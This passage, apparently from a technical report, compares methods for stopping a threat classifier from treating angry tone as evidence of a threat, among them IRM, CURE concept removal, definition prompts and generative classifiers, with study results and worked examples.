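Suppose anger agrees with the label for 90% of messages from one office and 70% from another. If a model uses only anger, the best log-odds for an angry message are 2.2 nats in the first office and 0.85 in the second, so no single score is best for both. A stated intention to harm means a threat in either office, so a model that relies on intentions can use the same score in both.

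The usual version of IRM adds a penalty for these conflicts to the loss:

$$\sum_{e}\Big[R^e(f)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\mid w=1}R^e(w\cdot f)\big\|^2\Big]$$

Here $R^e$ is the average loss in source $e$, $f$ is the model's score and $w$ is a number that multiplies every score. The penalty is positive if moving $w$ slightly above or below 1 would lower the loss in any source. The developer sets the penalty's strength with $\lambda$.

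Grunenwald and colleagues tested IRM on book reviews, news and film descriptions, with shortcuts they created in three ways. When the test data reversed the shortcut, IRM was between 6.9 and 58.1 points more accurate than ordinary training in all nine experiments. When the shortcut still held, IRM was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate. They also used biographies in which gender was correlated with profession. When that correlation was reversed, IRM's average accuracy over ten pairs of professions was 78.8%, compared with 43.4% for ordinary training.

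The results were less clear for actors' names in film reviews, because a pretrained model already associates some meaning with a famous name. The table shows how the strength of the penalty affected accuracy.

| Training | Overall test accuracy | Average drop from a misleading name |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.9% | 18.6 points |
| IRM, $\lambda = 10$ | 74.5% | 14.6 points |
| IRM, $\lambda = 100$ | 70.4% | 4.9 points |

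The weak penalty left most of the shortcut in place, and the strong one reduced accuracy even on unaltered reviews, from 75.9% to 71.6%. The remaining effect may be larger than 4.9 points, because opposite changes for positive and negative reviews partly cancel out. Grunenwald and colleagues conclude that developers have to calibrate the penalty carefully when a shortcut carries meaning.

They didn't test tone, which should be harder to handle than a name. Anger overlaps with the vocabulary of threats and is real evidence in ambiguous messages, so a penalty strong enough to suppress it might also suppress some of the defining content. IRM also can't detect the problem if the rate of anger among threats is the same in every source, and so is the rate among non-threats. That could easily happen if people who make threats are usually angry wherever they write.

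IRM can also go wrong when threats are more common in one source than another. If 10% of customer complaints are threats but only 0.2% of internal messages are, an ambiguous message should score about 4 nats higher when it is a complaint. The best classifier then differs between the sources even if it ignores tone. Grunenwald and colleagues kept prevalence constant across sources, and the company would have to do the same.

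Grunenwald and colleagues review earlier studies that found little benefit from IRM when the sources were existing genres of text. IRM did better when researchers built the sources to differ in a known bias, but to do this the company would still have to label tone. Grunenwald and colleagues trained only the last layer, so their gains may not carry over to full fine-tuning.

### Removing tone from the model's vectors

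Another approach is to remove the unwanted concept from the vectors before the classifier uses them. *CURE* (Kocak, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this for concepts such as food, which a classifier may associate with positive reviews. GPT-4o labels each review with a concept, and the researchers train a separate classifier to recognize that concept from the review's vector. They then train a small network to change the vector until the concept classifier does no better than chance.

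A network could meet that goal by making all the vectors alike, so a second network has to reconstruct the original vector from the changed one. This preserves most of the other information. A final training step adjusts how closely the classification vectors match the versions without the concept, so developers can choose how much of the concept to keep.

Kocak and colleagues tested three pretrained models on film reviews and on Yelp reviews where the concepts were balanced between positive and negative. Accuracy rose by 1.8 to 4.7 points. They also report a 10-point gain in F1, but only for RoBERTa on film reviews. Without the reconstruction step, RoBERTa's accuracy on Yelp was 79.8%, below the 89.3% it had with no treatment.

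They acknowledge that a concept can be useful evidence. For example, humorous film reviews are mostly positive, and the method can strengthen such a link instead of removing it.

A threat classifier that ignores tone would lose accuracy on ambiguous messages. Suppose that, judging by the words alone, "You'll regret this" has a 5% chance of being a threat, and that tone is as informative here as in the company's messages generally. An angry tone then raises the chance to 49%, and a calm one lowers it to 0.6%. Without tone, the classifier gives both versions 5%. Training on equal numbers of messages from all four cells reduces accuracy in a similar way, because the model learns to treat anger as no evidence of a threat.

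Removing a concept can also damage the content that defines the target concept if the two overlap in the model's vectors. When Ravuru and Srivastava used a standard method to erase the directions linked to a shortcut, BERT lost about 15 points of accuracy on MNLI, but the same method raised worst-group accuracy on CivilComments from 59.0% to 65.4%. Violent phrases such as "break your legs" express anger and describe the harm, so erasing anger from a threat classifier could well make it worse at detecting threats.

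### Telling the model what the label means

None of these training methods gives the model a definition of a threat. The 2026 study of feature strength tested prompts that defined the intended feature and told the model to ignore everything else. Compared with a neutral prompt, these prompts made fine-tuned models rely more on the named feature in the large majority of 1,326 tests. They usually helped when a model had been favoring another feature, as in the company's case, although models relied less on some of the strongest features when the prompt named them. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the prompts worked even for lying.

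The same instruction hardly affected linear probes. It changed the fine-tuned model's answer, but barely changed the vectors for the words of the passage, which the main probe used. The definition may work by making the model base its answers partly on intention from the start of training, which leaves less error for it to reduce by relying on anger.

To use this method, the company would have to fine-tune a language model that follows instructions and answers with a label. A standard BERT classifier isn't trained to follow a written definition, and the result for probes suggests that adding a definition to its input might not help much.

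The company could also skip fine-tuning and give a large model the full definition. The model never sees the company's training data, so it can't learn the correlation between anger and threats from it. It may still have tendencies of its own. For example, when Baes and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 their detailed rule for stigma, it raised fewer false alarms but missed more cases.

The large model's other drawback is that it is slow, but it could be used only on messages that a fast classifier has flagged. The classifier that relies on anger flagged 180 threats and 2,091 other messages out of 100,000. Suppose the large model confirms 95% of those threats and rejects 90% of the false alarms. Precision then rises from 7.9% to 45%, and recall falls from 90% to 85.5%. The 11 calm threats that the fast classifier missed would never reach the large model.

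### Generative classifiers

Some researchers hoped to avoid shortcuts by using generative classifiers. A standard, or discriminative, classifier estimates the probability of a label given the text. A generative classifier estimates the probability of the text given each label and chooses the label that makes the text most probable. Because it has to model the whole text, it might seem less likely to depend on a single cue.

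In the Amazon study *Generative vs Discriminative?*, Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite. They had a language model rewrite film reviews, most positive ones in Gen Z slang and most negative ones in imitation Shakespeare. They then tested classifiers on reviews with randomly assigned styles. When 90% of the training reviews followed the pattern, worst-group accuracy was about 27% for BERT and close to zero for a generative GPT-2. On CivilComments, it was 44.8% for BERT and 32.8% for the generative model.

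Their explanation is that a generative classifier learns everything that tends to accompany a label, including style. If most threats in the training data are angry, every angry word in a complaint makes the text more probable under the "threat" label, and one harmless clause may not outweigh those words.

BERT and GPT-2 also differ in design and pretraining, so that comparison alone doesn't isolate the cause. But Kasa and colleagues found the same pattern with artificial data and two small networks of nearly equal size. A hybrid GPT-2, which processes the text first and then predicts the label as the next word, often did better than the purely generative one. It also beat BERT on CivilComments at two of the four model sizes, by 10 and 12 points. The study didn't cover large models given only a prompt.

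### What each method needs

The table compares the methods for the threat classifier. Every method also needs labeled messages from all four cells for a final test.

| Method | Tone labels | Calm threats for training | Other requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Every training message | Yes | Early stopping |
| Training twice | A small validation set | Yes | A first model that makes informative errors |
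| Retraining the last layer | A small balanced set | Yes | Intentions already present in the summary vector |
| IRM | None, if existing sources differ enough | Helpful | Sources with similar prevalence |
| CURE | Every training message | Helpful | Little overlap between tone and defining content |
| Fine-tuning with a definition | None | Helpful | A clear definition and a model that can follow it |
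| Prompting a large model | None | None | A clear definition and more computing |

Retraining the last layer is the easiest experiment, since it takes minutes and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. But it would require some of the 109 calm threats that are also needed for fine-tuning and testing. If the company divided them equally among the three, each would get about 36, and a measured recall of 50% on 36 messages has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. Writing a definition doesn't require any calm threats, so the company should try that first and keep more of them for the test.
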